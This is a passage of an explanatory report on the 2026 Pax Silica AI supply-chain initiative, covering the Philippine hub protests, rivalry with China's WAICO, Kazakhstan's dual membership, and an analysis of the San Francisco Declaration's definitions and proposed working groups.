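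President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. told the country in July that the hub would bring "quality jobs" and make Philippine industry more competitive (Giella, 2026, *Why Donald Trump's AI Pax Silica Project Prompted Protests in Philippines*). The Philippines has large deposits of nickel, copper and other minerals, and supporters hope that foreign investors will bring the skills and factories it needs to do more than export raw materials.

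STOP US War, a coalition of scientists and technologists, argues instead that the Philippines would keep supplying raw materials while the more valuable manufacturing stayed abroad. The number of jobs created on the 4,000 acres depends largely on which companies move in. A chip-packaging plant can employ thousands of people, while a data centre needs relatively few once it is running.

### The dispute over US law and immunity

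In May 2026 a disagreement broke out over who would govern the site. During Helberg's visit on 18 May, Joshua Bingcang, president of the Bases Conversion and Development Authority, the Philippine agency in charge of the land, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under US law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippine government had refused and that the hub would remain under Philippine law and jurisdiction.

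Helberg denied on 25 May that the United States had sought diplomatic immunity. He complained on X that people had misread his earlier remarks, and said Washington wanted investors to know which rules would apply to them. A State Department spokesperson later declined to directly address the difference between the two accounts.

The accounts clearly conflict on immunity, but less so on the use of US law, since a zone with American commercial rules would be one way to give investors legal certainty. Some countries have chosen similar arrangements. Dubai's financial centre, for example, has its own courts and commercial laws based on English common law. But in the Philippines, a former American colony that hosted large US bases until the early 1990s, a request for American law on former base land was bound to cause suspicion. Members of the left-wing Makabayan bloc in Congress argued that special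 legal arrangements for foreigners could violate the constitution. Government agencies repeated that Philippine law would apply.

### Objections from farmers and environmental groups

Opposition began in April, soon after the Philippines joined. The farmers' organisation Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas called the proposed zone a "massive sellout" and warned that it would speed up the conversion of farmland and displace farming and fishing communities. Maxwell, citing the New York Times, reports that more than 70 organisations have since formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Opponents fear that the hub could displace hundreds of Ayta, an Indigenous people with ancestral lands in Tarlac.

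The Center for Environmental Concerns' *Environmentalists Stand with Workers, Farmers and Indigenous Peoples against Pax Silica* (2026) calls on the government to respect the Ayta's right to free, prior and informed consent. Under this principle, a developer needs a community's agreement before work starts on its land, and the community must be free to refuse.

One objection to the hub is its water use, which the government estimates could reach 90 million litres a day, enough for about 600,000 people at 150 litres each. Residents and activists say water and electricity are already limited in the area. Other groups worry about waste from chip factories, or argue that a site so closely tied to US strategy could become a target in a war.

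The government's main reply came from Ceferino Rodolfo, an undersecretary at the trade department, who said the foreign companies would have to offset the social and environmental costs of their projects without government subsidies. If the government enforces this, it would answer the complaint that taxpayers will pay for the damage. It does less for people who would lose their land, and a company cannot offset its water use with money if the area does not have enough water.

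### The protests of November 2026

Protests grew in the days before Trump's visit to Manila for the summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), held from 15 to 17 November. Police arrested three University of Makati students after a demonstration against Pax Silica, according to *Cops arrest 3 University of Makati students after anti-Pax Silica protest* (Sanz, 2026). An alliance of human rights groups demanded their release, and a bishop urged the public to oppose both Pax Silica and large-scale mining, according to headlines collected in the Daily Tribune's *No to Pax Silica*.

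The largest confrontation came on 15 November, the day the ten governments signed the declaration in San Francisco. Demonstrators tried to march from Liwasang Bonifacio, a square in central Manila, to the convention centre hosting the summit. Police clashed with them there and in Muntinlupa, a city to the south. The Center for Environmental Concerns said that police had also stopped delegations travelling to Manila from other regions, and that one protester reported being hit on the head with a riot shield.

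Police arrested more than 300 people that day, according to Giella of Newsweek, who cites unnamed reports. KAPATID, a group that supports political prisoners, said the number of political prisoners in the country had risen from 551 to 857 in a single day. That increase of 306 only weakly confirms Giella's figure, because the two may have a common source. Some of those arrested may not have been protesting against the hub, since the demonstrations also opposed Trump's visit and the war in Iran.

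Amnesty International called for the protesters' immediate release and accused the police of "widespread violations against the right to protest" and of targeting journalists. The national police chief, Jose Melencio Nartatez Jr., said that he had told officers to use "maximum tolerance" and that their job was not to suppress legitimate concerns. The reported injuries and number of arrests are hard to reconcile with that instruction, but they do not show who started each clash.

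The arrests did not end the protests. In *Overcoming police brutality, protests continue vs. Trump, Pax Silica*, Gutoman (2026) quotes a protester saying that police harassment "does not deter us". The left-wing alliance BAYAN planned another march to the convention centre on 17 November, the day Trump was due to arrive, and one towards the presidential palace on 18 November. Opponents had expected a framework agreement on Pax Silica to be signed during his visit, although on 15 November the Center for Environmental Concerns still called this only a possibility.

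## June to September 2026: Washington and Beijing compete for members

The State Department hoped its projects in Panama and the Philippines would show governments what they could gain from Pax Silica. From July 2026, governments also had a Chinese offer to consider, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By mid-August the department had drafted a letter warning governments that they could not belong to both.

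### The AI Opportunity statement

The United States gave governments a way to side with it on AI without joining Pax Silica. At the second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June, 35 countries and regions signed a short policy statement, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. News reports usually call it the "AI Opportunity Statement", but its full title, in the copy on the Japanese ministry's website, is *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*.

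The signers support regulation that encourages innovation and investment. They plan joint research on energy, critical minerals and semiconductors, and will explore jointly exporting their "AI stack", the full set of hardware and software. They also want venture capital to cross borders more easily and more companies to have access to computing power. Like the founding declaration, the statement creates no duties. It does not mention China or prevent signers from joining other organisations.

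Many governments signed both texts. The founding declaration had 24 signatories at the end of June, so at least 11 of the 35 were outside Pax Silica. One was Bahrain, whose ambassador in Washington signed, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports.

Members of Pax Silica have access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, while those that signed only the statement have symbolically agreed on a "common purpose" with the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). Signing the statement let a government like Bahrain's take a first step with little commitment.

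### What WAICO is and what it offers

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization is based. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation on AI and keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

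Any state can join. A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out, and the council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities:

- helping developing countries build AI skills and gain access to the technology, through training and joint research
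- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and building open-source projects together
- supporting the UN's work on AI and digital development

WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica but covers less of the AI supply chain. None of its three priorities concerns minerals, chip factories or export controls.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | Washington, December 2025 | Shanghai, July 2026 |
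| Form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation |
| Permanent bodies | None in the founding declaration | Council and secretariat |
| Who can join | No published criteria | Any state |
| Main subject | Secure supply chains | Access to AI, training and governance |
| Members in August 2026 | 25 | 38 |

China's AI alliance grew quickly at first. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and SESEC's list of 37 members also includes Dominica. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, citing the South China Morning Post, put the total at 38 about a month after the founding. A centre linked to the Chinese government estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China accounts for roughly a third of that population,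 and most of the other members have little AI technology of their own.

It is less clear what members will receive. Two reports of China's offer to developing countries differ, though neither version would pay for many data centres. The Next Web reports that China promised 5,000 places on AI training courses, whereas MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* describes the offer as funding for 5,000 research projects.

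China's most attractive offer is probably its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama across 2026. But a country can download Qwen without joining WAICO, so the popularity of Chinese models is a poor measure of the value of membership. Reuters reports that the Chinese government is considering limiting foreign access to some of the country's leading models.

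European researchers at CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, consider China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but think dismissing it would be a mistake. They are particularly concerned about Serbia, a candidate for EU membership and a founding member of WAICO. SESEC asks whether an organisation open to everyone will produce real pluralism or whether its members will just adopt Chinese standards.

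### The draft letter

On 14 August Reuters reported on an internal State Department draft addressed to all 35 signers of the AI Opportunity statement. The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urges governments to "choose deliberately". It describes signing the founding declaration as a commitment and not just "a membership subscription", and says a government that makes this commitment could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

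The draft does not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that officials had written it to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

A government could argue that WAICO's expectations do not conflict with those of Pax Silica, especially since neither the founding declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement forbids other memberships. The founding declaration also has no voting procedure, so it is unclear who would decide to exclude a signatory. In practice, the United States could stop inviting a government to meetings or keep it out of new projects.

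The State Department has apparently never sent the letter. It refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents" and had not publicly adopted the draft's position a week later, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The Next Web described the letter as still unsent later in August, and no public sign of it has appeared since. The leak may have partly served the letter's purpose, because every government concerned could read the main points in the press.

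### Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Singapore

Kazakhstan is the only government in both Pax Silica and WAICO, and the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for it each time. He signed Pax Silica's founding declaration and the AI Opportunity statement in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). China's foreign ministry names him among those who signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. No other Pax Silica member appears on SESEC's list of 37. On 22 October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, still found only Kazakhstan in both.

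Kazakhstan did not visibly change course after the leak. Four days later, its academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to build an AI platform for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Kazakh officials did not comment publicly on the country's two memberships.

Kazakhstan depends far more on American hardware than on anything Pax Silica has given it so far. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. A planned $10 billion data centre complex at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, would run 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's newest. Export licences give Washington more leverage over Kazakhstan than the threat of exclusion from a non-binding declaration.

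Kazakhstan has leverage too. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to US civilian reactors. A Kazakh mining company also plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, which would give chipmakers a source outside China. Expelling Kazakhstan would therefore weaken Pax Silica in one of the areas where it most needs new suppliers.

Uzbekistan, a founding member of WAICO, has not joined Pax Silica but wants more American technology. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said on 24 August that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models and that Chinese open-source models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he added.

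Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, had been invited to join WAICO but had not accepted by 9 September. Josephine Teo, its digital minister, told Parliament that day that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other work with China and its other international commitments on AI. In her answer, published as *MDDI's Response to PQ on Singapore's Position* (2026), she said that such initiatives serve different purposes and comparing them one to one is "less meaningful" than looking at the whole relationship with each partner. RUSI's October finding means that Singapore had still not joined by then. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

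Most of Singapore's neighbours have joined WAICO instead. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were founding members, and Brunei and Vietnam joined soon afterwards. The Philippines is the only other ASEAN member in Pax Silica. Teo said ASEAN had no common position on either group. Indonesia and Vietnam are also on the State Department's list of priority countries for expanding its cargo-verification system, so a strict rule against dual membership could hinder that expansion.

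### China's replies

Chinese officials began making their case before WAICO existed. On 5 June the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). On the day of WAICO's founding ceremony another spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China opposed "drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026).

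Lin responded to the draft letter on 19 August. He said that China firmly opposed "taking sides and camp-based confrontation" and that all countries had the right to choose their own partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He also called for respect for countries' "digital sovereignty", the idea Helberg opposes. The Next Web says Europeans mostly use the term for control over their own infrastructure and data. For China it also means that other governments should not interfere in a country's choices.

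The ministry's next reply concerned Panama, where the US embassy had told the press that the planned cargo-verification system was still under evaluation. Some media called the system a tool for shutting China out of technology supply chains. On 10 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that exclusive groupings and geopolitical calculations would not help Latin America, the Caribbean or the rest of the Global South progress, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). He offered to work with the region on a fairer system of AI governance, but did not discuss how the cargo system would work.

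Washington and Beijing both have supporters in Latin America and the Caribbean. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined Pax Silica in June, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica joined WAICO.

China gives up little by defending freedom of choice, because most WAICO members have no offer from Pax Silica to turn down. China's own conduct is less open than these statements imply. It requires export licences for rare earths and has limited its own companies' choices by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

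### Should governments have to choose?

The first argument for making Pax Silica members choose between Washington and Beijing is that a member working closely with China on AI might let Chinese companies use American chips or tell China about other members' plans. The Times of Central Asia, which is otherwise sympathetic to Kazakhstan's position, calls Washington's concern understandable. There is no public evidence that Kazakhstan has done either.

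According to Reuters, the United States hopes that making countries choose will deprive China of the resources it needs to build the most advanced AI. This second argument seems weaker, because Kazakhstan could leave WAICO and still sell minerals to China, its neighbour and a major customer.

Opponents think the demand could backfire. The China analyst Rui Ma, quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, argues that the world sees one side using supply chains as a weapon while the other promotes open technology, and that alliances are not permanent. Choosing would also hurt poorer countries more than rich ones, since they rely more on cheap Chinese models.

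Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore thinks WAICO could give Singapore technology it cannot develop at home and make it less dependent on the United States, according to *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Other analysts warn that Singapore could face American technology sanctions and that joining might limit its dealings with partners closer to Washington. In *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) believe that Southeast Asia can still work with both sides if its governments first get better organised.

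Governments may also have more than two suppliers to choose from. Dhanani (2026) observes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are expanding the technology they offer to the Global South. India, Qatar and the UAE belong to Pax Silica, so a country that the United States excluded might still buy from other members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that richer countries still follow Washington by default because middle powers have not built a complementary framework of their own. Brookings takes France's initial opposition to EU membership of Pax Silica as a sign of how divided Europe is.

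The Times of Central Asia suggests that it is more practical to ask what Kazakhstan has agreed to do in WAICO and whether any of it affects a specific Pax Silica project. This seems better than a general ban. Training engineers in Shanghai poses little risk to American chips, but giving a Chinese company remote access to Nvidia processors in a data centre could defeat the purpose of US export controls. Washington can already address that risk through conditions on export licences, whichever organisations the buyer's government has joined.

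## 15 November 2026: what the San Francisco Declaration says

In November, ten Pax Silica members agreed on definitions of "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" in the San Francisco Declaration. Members had recognised the importance of protecting both in the founding declaration, but had not explained what either term covered. The founding declaration contained few commitments, although US officials described membership as a commitment in the draft letter leaked in August.

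### The signing

Officials from the ten governments signed the declaration on Sunday, 15 November, at the Pax Silica Founders Retreat, which Helberg convened in San Francisco. President Trump was to meet President Xi in Shenzhen days later. Seven of the ten governments had signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025, and the other three, Qatar, the UAE and India, were the next to join.

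Early reports did not all name the same countries. iNews24's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026), a South Korean article relaying a Financial Times story, names nine governments "and others" but does not mention Singapore. The State Department's list and the photo caption in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, both include Singapore.

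Helberg called the declaration historic because the partners had agreed to treat the security of the technology and the infrastructure behind it as a shared responsibility. The State Department said the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The baseline is mainly the two definitions, and the path is a set of five proposed working groups on pro-innovation policy; SI adoption; supply chain cooperation; safe harbours and security hubs; and SI security and resilience.

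Times of Oman published a detailed account of the clauses by the Indian news agency ANI. ANI worked from the State Department's press release and paraphrased most of the text, so arguments that depend on a single word are tentative.

### What "SI" means

The founding declaration refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)", but eleven months later the State Department wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director also use the term in a joint statement on cryptography and cybersecurity. The government's reason for adopting it is unclear.

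AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. If the signers used the word this way, their declaration would be about supplying future machines and might not apply to an ordinary data centre today.

The rest of the text suggests they meant AI in general. One working group would promote the adoption of SI across key economic sectors, which makes sense only if businesses can already buy it. The press has mostly read the term this way. iNews24 translates one clause as referring to "sensitive AI technologies", and Bureaucracy Times writes of "advanced artificial intelligence".

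An "SI supply chain" is therefore the same as the AI supply chain, but the wording could still matter in marginal cases. For example, a government unwilling to restrict sales of an older chip, such as one used for image recognition in a factory camera, could argue that the chip has nothing to do with superintelligence.

### Sensitive technologies

The first protected category covers what is essential to SI supply chains, from goods, components, materials and other production inputs to software, knowledge and manufacturing capability. Besides finished chips, it could include a purified chemical, the trained weights of an AI model, or an engineer's knowledge of how to get more working chips from each wafer. Manufacturing capability is hard to steal all at once, but a company can lose it gradually as competitors hire its staff and copy its methods.

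The signers then apply a test based on what would happen if the wrong people got hold of the technology. A technology is sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" could do any of the following:

- give them a significant military or intelligence advantage
- create undue economic leverage
- pose a risk to national and economic security

The last of these is broad enough to include the other two. The signers also consider economic security fundamental to national security, so a technology could pass the test even if its loss would mainly hurt a country's industry.

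It is unclear whether "acquisition" includes legal purchases. If "illicit" applies to acquisition as well as transfer, the test covers only theft, smuggling and similar conduct. If it applies only to transfer, a licensed sale to a hostile buyer is also one of the losses the signers want to prevent. The Korean translation in iNews24 is also ambiguous. The Trump administration has good reason to prefer the narrower reading, because it licensed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2026.

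The San Francisco Declaration also leaves open who counts as hostile. The phrase could apply to a government, a company or a criminal group, and each signer can draw up its own list. Even so, the wording is a change from the signed founding declaration, which mentioned no adversary.

It makes more sense to count a technology as sensitive only if it is essential and its loss would be dangerous. ANI writes that the category "includes" technologies that meet this test, which might mean that being essential is enough. But ordinary copper wire would then be a sensitive technology, since no data centre can run without it.

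### Critical infrastructure

The second category covers the physical and digital systems that support SI supply chains and essential services. It includes ports, terminals, transport networks, communications and logistics systems, information technology, energy networks, and the digital platforms used to coordinate and manage them. Infrastructure counts as critical if its disruption, degradation or hostile control, or the unauthorised exposure of data flowing through it, could significantly harm the signers' economic functions and essential services.

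The two categories cover different dangers. The harm from a stolen chip design comes from what the thief can do with it, since the design still works for its owner. The main danger to a port or a power line is that it will stop working or that someone else will control it.

Data exposure falls in the second category but is a danger of the first kind. A port's records can show which factory is receiving which equipment, and an outsider can learn this without disrupting any shipments. The State Department raised a similar concern about rival governments' logistics platforms when it sought bids for the Silicon Highway in Panama.

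In ANI's account, the word "hostile" applies only to control. Disruption and degradation can have any cause, including an earthquake, a software fault or a war between other countries, so the category is as much about resilience as about espionage or sabotage. The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, for example, would count because it interrupted helium supplies to chip plants, whatever the intentions of those who closed it.

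The harm has to fall on the signers, but the infrastructure can apparently be anywhere. The Panama Canal and the port of Rotterdam could both qualify, although neither Panama nor the Netherlands was among the ten. The signers have no authority over such places, so they would have to protect them by persuading or paying the host country.

### Applying the tests to a machine part, port software and a power supply

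The definitions settle some cases easily and leave others almost entirely to national officials. The droplet generator in an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is an easy case. It fires about 50,000 drops of molten tin a second into the path of a laser, which turns them into a plasma that gives off the light for printing chips. The generator is a component, and the machine cannot work without it. If a hostile government obtained one, its engineers could study it to help build their own machine and eventually make advanced chips for weapons. The design drawings would also qualify, as knowledge.

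An ordinary vacuum valve from the same machine is harder to classify. The machine needs it too, but many companies make similar valves for other industries, and a hostile buyer would learn little from it. The Declaration establishes that a component can be sensitive but gives no technical threshold for distinguishing the valve from the droplet generator.

Even when two signers agree that a part is sensitive, they can treat it differently. One might require an export licence for every sale, while another might only warn manufacturers about theft. Some US senators want to close gaps like this by making allies match American export restrictions.

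The software that runs a port terminal could fall into either category. It shows crane operators which container to move and where to put it, and records what is inside. Software is on the list of sensitive technologies, but terminal operators around the world can buy this kind. A hostile actor who obtained a copy would probably gain little military advantage or economic leverage, so the software fails the test for sensitive technologies.

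The San Francisco Declaration specifically includes terminals and coordination platforms in critical infrastructure. A failure in one of these could leave thousands of containers stuck in a port. An ordinary commercial product can therefore become critical once a large port depends on it.

The wording does not specify how important the port has to be. Finished chips mostly travel by air, so the seaports that matter most to AI may be those that handle minerals, chemicals and heavy electrical equipment. A government would have to decide whether a stoppage at a particular port would cause "significant" harm.

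It would also have to decide what hostile control means. A Chinese company might supply the software or run the terminal under a long lease. One signer might consider that a normal commercial contract, while another might consider it hostile control even if the company had never misused its position. The definition does not favor either view.

A data centre usually gets its electricity from the grid through a substation, with batteries and generators for backup and a control system that switches between them. The signers' list includes energy networks, so the grid connection is covered. The batteries and generators are not a network in the usual sense, but they are physical systems that support the AI supply chain, so they are probably covered too.

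A data centre's control system may be its weakest point. *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, says US data centres attract foreign adversaries because they hold a lot of sensitive data, contain export-controlled chips, and depend on control systems that an attacker can manipulate. It adds that US agencies have warned of state-sponsored attackers gaining access to infrastructure networks now so they can attack later. A government could reasonably call that access hostile control, even if the attacker has not yet disrupted anything.

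Whether the power supply is critical depends mostly on what the data centre does. A power cut at a centre that processes hospital records or bank payments could interrupt essential services. The same cut at one that trains AI models might set a company's work back several days but do little damage to the wider economy. A backup site elsewhere would reduce the harm in either case.

A different problem arises if a transformer breaks at the same data centre, because the operator might have to wait years for a new one or might have only one country to buy it from. Few governments worry about a hostile country stealing a transformer. The clause on dependence deals directly with this supply problem, which neither protected category does.

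### Dependence, coercion and unfair competition

The signers consider it essential to reduce "excessive dependencies" by building diversified and trusted supply chains. They expect this to make them collectively more resilient and preserve their access to critical technologies and resources.

"Diversified" and "trusted" are separate requirements. Rare earth magnets currently meet neither for most of the signers, since nearly all these magnets come from China. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are trusted because they come from a friendly country, but not diversified because only one company, ASML, sells them. A fire at ASML could do as much damage as an embargo.

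The clause sets no numerical threshold for excessive dependence and does not name a supplier. A signer could therefore apply it to its own reliance on American AI chips, which Washington can cut off by refusing export licences. The State Department probably did not intend this reading, but it would be hard to dismiss on the wording alone.

The signers also recognise that they should address economic coercion, breaks in supply, and non-market policies and practices. They say these policies and practices distort competition, with effects on investment and innovation. The mention of economic coercion is new. The Lithuanian government's published copy of the signed founding declaration does not contain the word "coercion" or any form of it. The nearest phrase, "coercive dependencies", appears only in the probable draft that NE Global printed.

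This clause recognises the importance of the problem but does not commit the signers to a particular response. If China stopped selling rare earths to Japan alone, this clause would not oblige the other nine signers to share their stockpiles or impose tariffs. The EU has gone further with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, which allows it to restrict trade and investment with a country that puts economic pressure on the EU or one of its members.

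The declaration is about security, but it covers subsidies and overcapacity because subsidised competitors can undo attempts to diversify by driving new refineries out of business. The signers want to protect private investment for the same reason.

### Enforcement and access

The signers call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both categories from "undue access, influence or control". In the founding declaration, members had only recognised the importance of cooperating on enforcement. The signers now seem to be asking for more effort, but each government still writes its own rules. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

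Influence is broader than control. A foreign investor with a 10% stake in a chip company and a seat on its board does not control the company, but may see confidential plans and affect what it sells. Governments that screen foreign investment look at such stakes. The clause gives them some political support for doing so, but does not define when influence becomes "undue".

The signers present these protections as compatible with sharing technology among themselves. They want to promote innovation and technological leadership among "aligned partners", ensure "mutually beneficial access" to emerging technologies, and keep competition fair. The wording on access is weaker than in the founding declaration, whose members said they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. "Mutually beneficial" also suggests that a partner should offer something in return,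 such as minerals, capital or factory sites. The earlier wording still applies to all ten governments, since each signed the founding declaration.

Access and protection can conflict, because any advanced chip that reaches a partner country could be resold or rented to a hostile actor. The day after the signing, for example, BIS added licence requirements for chip sales to Singapore because of the risk of diversion, so aligned partners are evidently not exempt from American export controls.

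The signers also affirm that "the vigilance of all" makes each of them safer, and say they are acting in defence of their peoples' prosperity and independence. This sounds a little like the language of a military alliance, but the signers promise each other only vigilance, whereas NATO members agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all and to assist the victim. The founding declaration spoke of prosperity, technological progress and economic security, but not independence. Adding it fits the new concern with coercion, since a government that gives in to economic pressure loses some of its freedom to decide.

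### How it differs from the founding declaration

Much of the San Francisco text expands on one sentence in the founding declaration about enforcing policies that protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The table compares the two texts, using ANI's account for the second.

| Subject | Founding declaration, December 2025 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
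| Name for the technology | Artificial intelligence (AI) | Super Intelligence (SI) |
| Sensitive technologies | Mentioned without a definition | Defined by type and by the danger if hostile actors obtain them |
| Critical infrastructure | Mentioned without a definition | Defined by type and by the harm from disruption, degradation, hostile control or data exposure |
| Source of the threat | No actor specified | "Hostile actors", not named |
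| Dependence | Reduce excessive dependencies and find suppliers committed to fair market practices | Reduce excessive dependencies through diversified and trusted supply chains |
| Economic coercion | Not mentioned | Recognised as important to address |
| Non-market practices | Address them, with overcapacity and dumping given as examples | Address them because they distort competition |
| Enforcement | Importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" | Stronger enforcement of national policies |
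| Access to technology | Members "will endeavor" to provide the full range to trusted partners | Importance of mutually beneficial access |
| Follow-up | No bodies or meetings | Five proposed working groups |

The definitions are the most useful addition. In December 2025 two governments could agree to protect sensitive technologies while one was thinking of chip designs and the other of missile parts. They now share a list of types of sensitive technology and a set of questions about the consequences of losing them. Governments will know what they disagree about if their answers differ, as with the vacuum valve.

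The San Francisco Declaration also gives more attention than the founding declaration to protecting what its signatories already have, though it still supports innovation and wider use of AI. The founding declaration was largely about growth, with passages on new markets, private enterprise and the renewal of older industries. It called on members to build trusted networks, including cables and data centres.

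### What the text leaves out

The declaration does not name China, which makes it easier for governments that trade heavily with China to sign. The omission also means the clauses could apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea or a private company.

Press accounts mention no list of protected technologies either, although a non-binding agreement can have one. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, is not a treaty, but it publishes long lists with technical thresholds that each member applies through its own laws. Six of the ten signers (the United States, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) belong to it and already work from a common list that covers some chip-making equipment. Customs officers and exporters can check goods against a list, but members have to negotiate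 every change, and Wassenaar decides by consensus with Russia among its members. The San Francisco definitions are much less precise, but a government can apply them to a new technology without waiting for the others to agree.

Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration leaves open what federal money the United States has committed. The published accounts mention no deadline and no penalty for failing to act. A signer that did nothing would face only political consequences, which would be small unless the other signers complained publicly.

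The safety of AI models is another gap. In the founding declaration, members called trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". The clauses reported from San Francisco address the risk that hostile actors might steal a powerful model, but not the harm the model could do through its owner's use or its own errors. A government could therefore guard a dangerous model well and meet the declaration's aims without ever testing it. The working group on SI security and resilience might take up the subject, but its name could equally refer to protecting chips and data centres.

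The accounts do not mention a clause on legal status either, and the founding declaration has none. An agreement can be a treaty under the Vienna Convention whatever its title, so calling the text a declaration does not settle its legal status. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. The court looked at the text of the minutes and found specific commitments, including the terms on which the dispute could go to court.

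The San Francisco text would probably fail that test. In its firmest language, the signers promise to strengthen efforts to protect sensitive technologies. A court would have very little to enforce, because almost any new effort would keep that promise.

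## How the commitments would be carried out

The San Francisco Declaration proposes five working groups and calls for stronger enforcement of the ten signers' own policies. As of early December 2026, no signer had announced a chair or a first meeting date for any of the groups. Bureaucracy Times wrote on 3 December that it was unclear how Congress and the public could judge the results.

Less than three weeks had passed since the signing, so the lack of news meant little. The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which the Atlantic Council counts among earlier American efforts of this kind, took longer. Its supply chain agreement took effect in February 2024, and members did not elect chairs for its main bodies until that July. But Helberg had already said in a talk at the Hudson Institute in late January 2026 that Pax Silica would create "functional working groups" that draw on each partner's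 particular expertise, and almost ten months later the groups were still a proposal.

### What the five groups could produce

Times of Oman lists each group's subject but no tasks, members or deadlines. The groups' names and the projects Pax Silica has already begun are the best clues to what the groups might produce.

The group on pro-innovation policy frameworks would probably continue the work of the AI Opportunity statement, whose signers favour growth over strict regulation. It could publish shared principles quickly, but these would add little to that statement. Common rules would be more useful but harder to agree on, because national laws differ. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems, while Japan's 2025 law contains no penalties. A modest but practical result would be for signers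 to accept each other's security tests, so that a company could test a server once and sell it in several countries.

Another group would promote the adoption of SI across key economic sectors, though the published accounts do not name those sectors. Governments have the most influence over their own purchases, so this group could write a model contract that includes security requirements, for use by hospitals, ports and ministries. It could also take over training. In June, Pax Silica started the Foundry School, a workforce programme with Stanford University, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Wider adoption would give new suppliers more customers, though it would not protect anything by itself.

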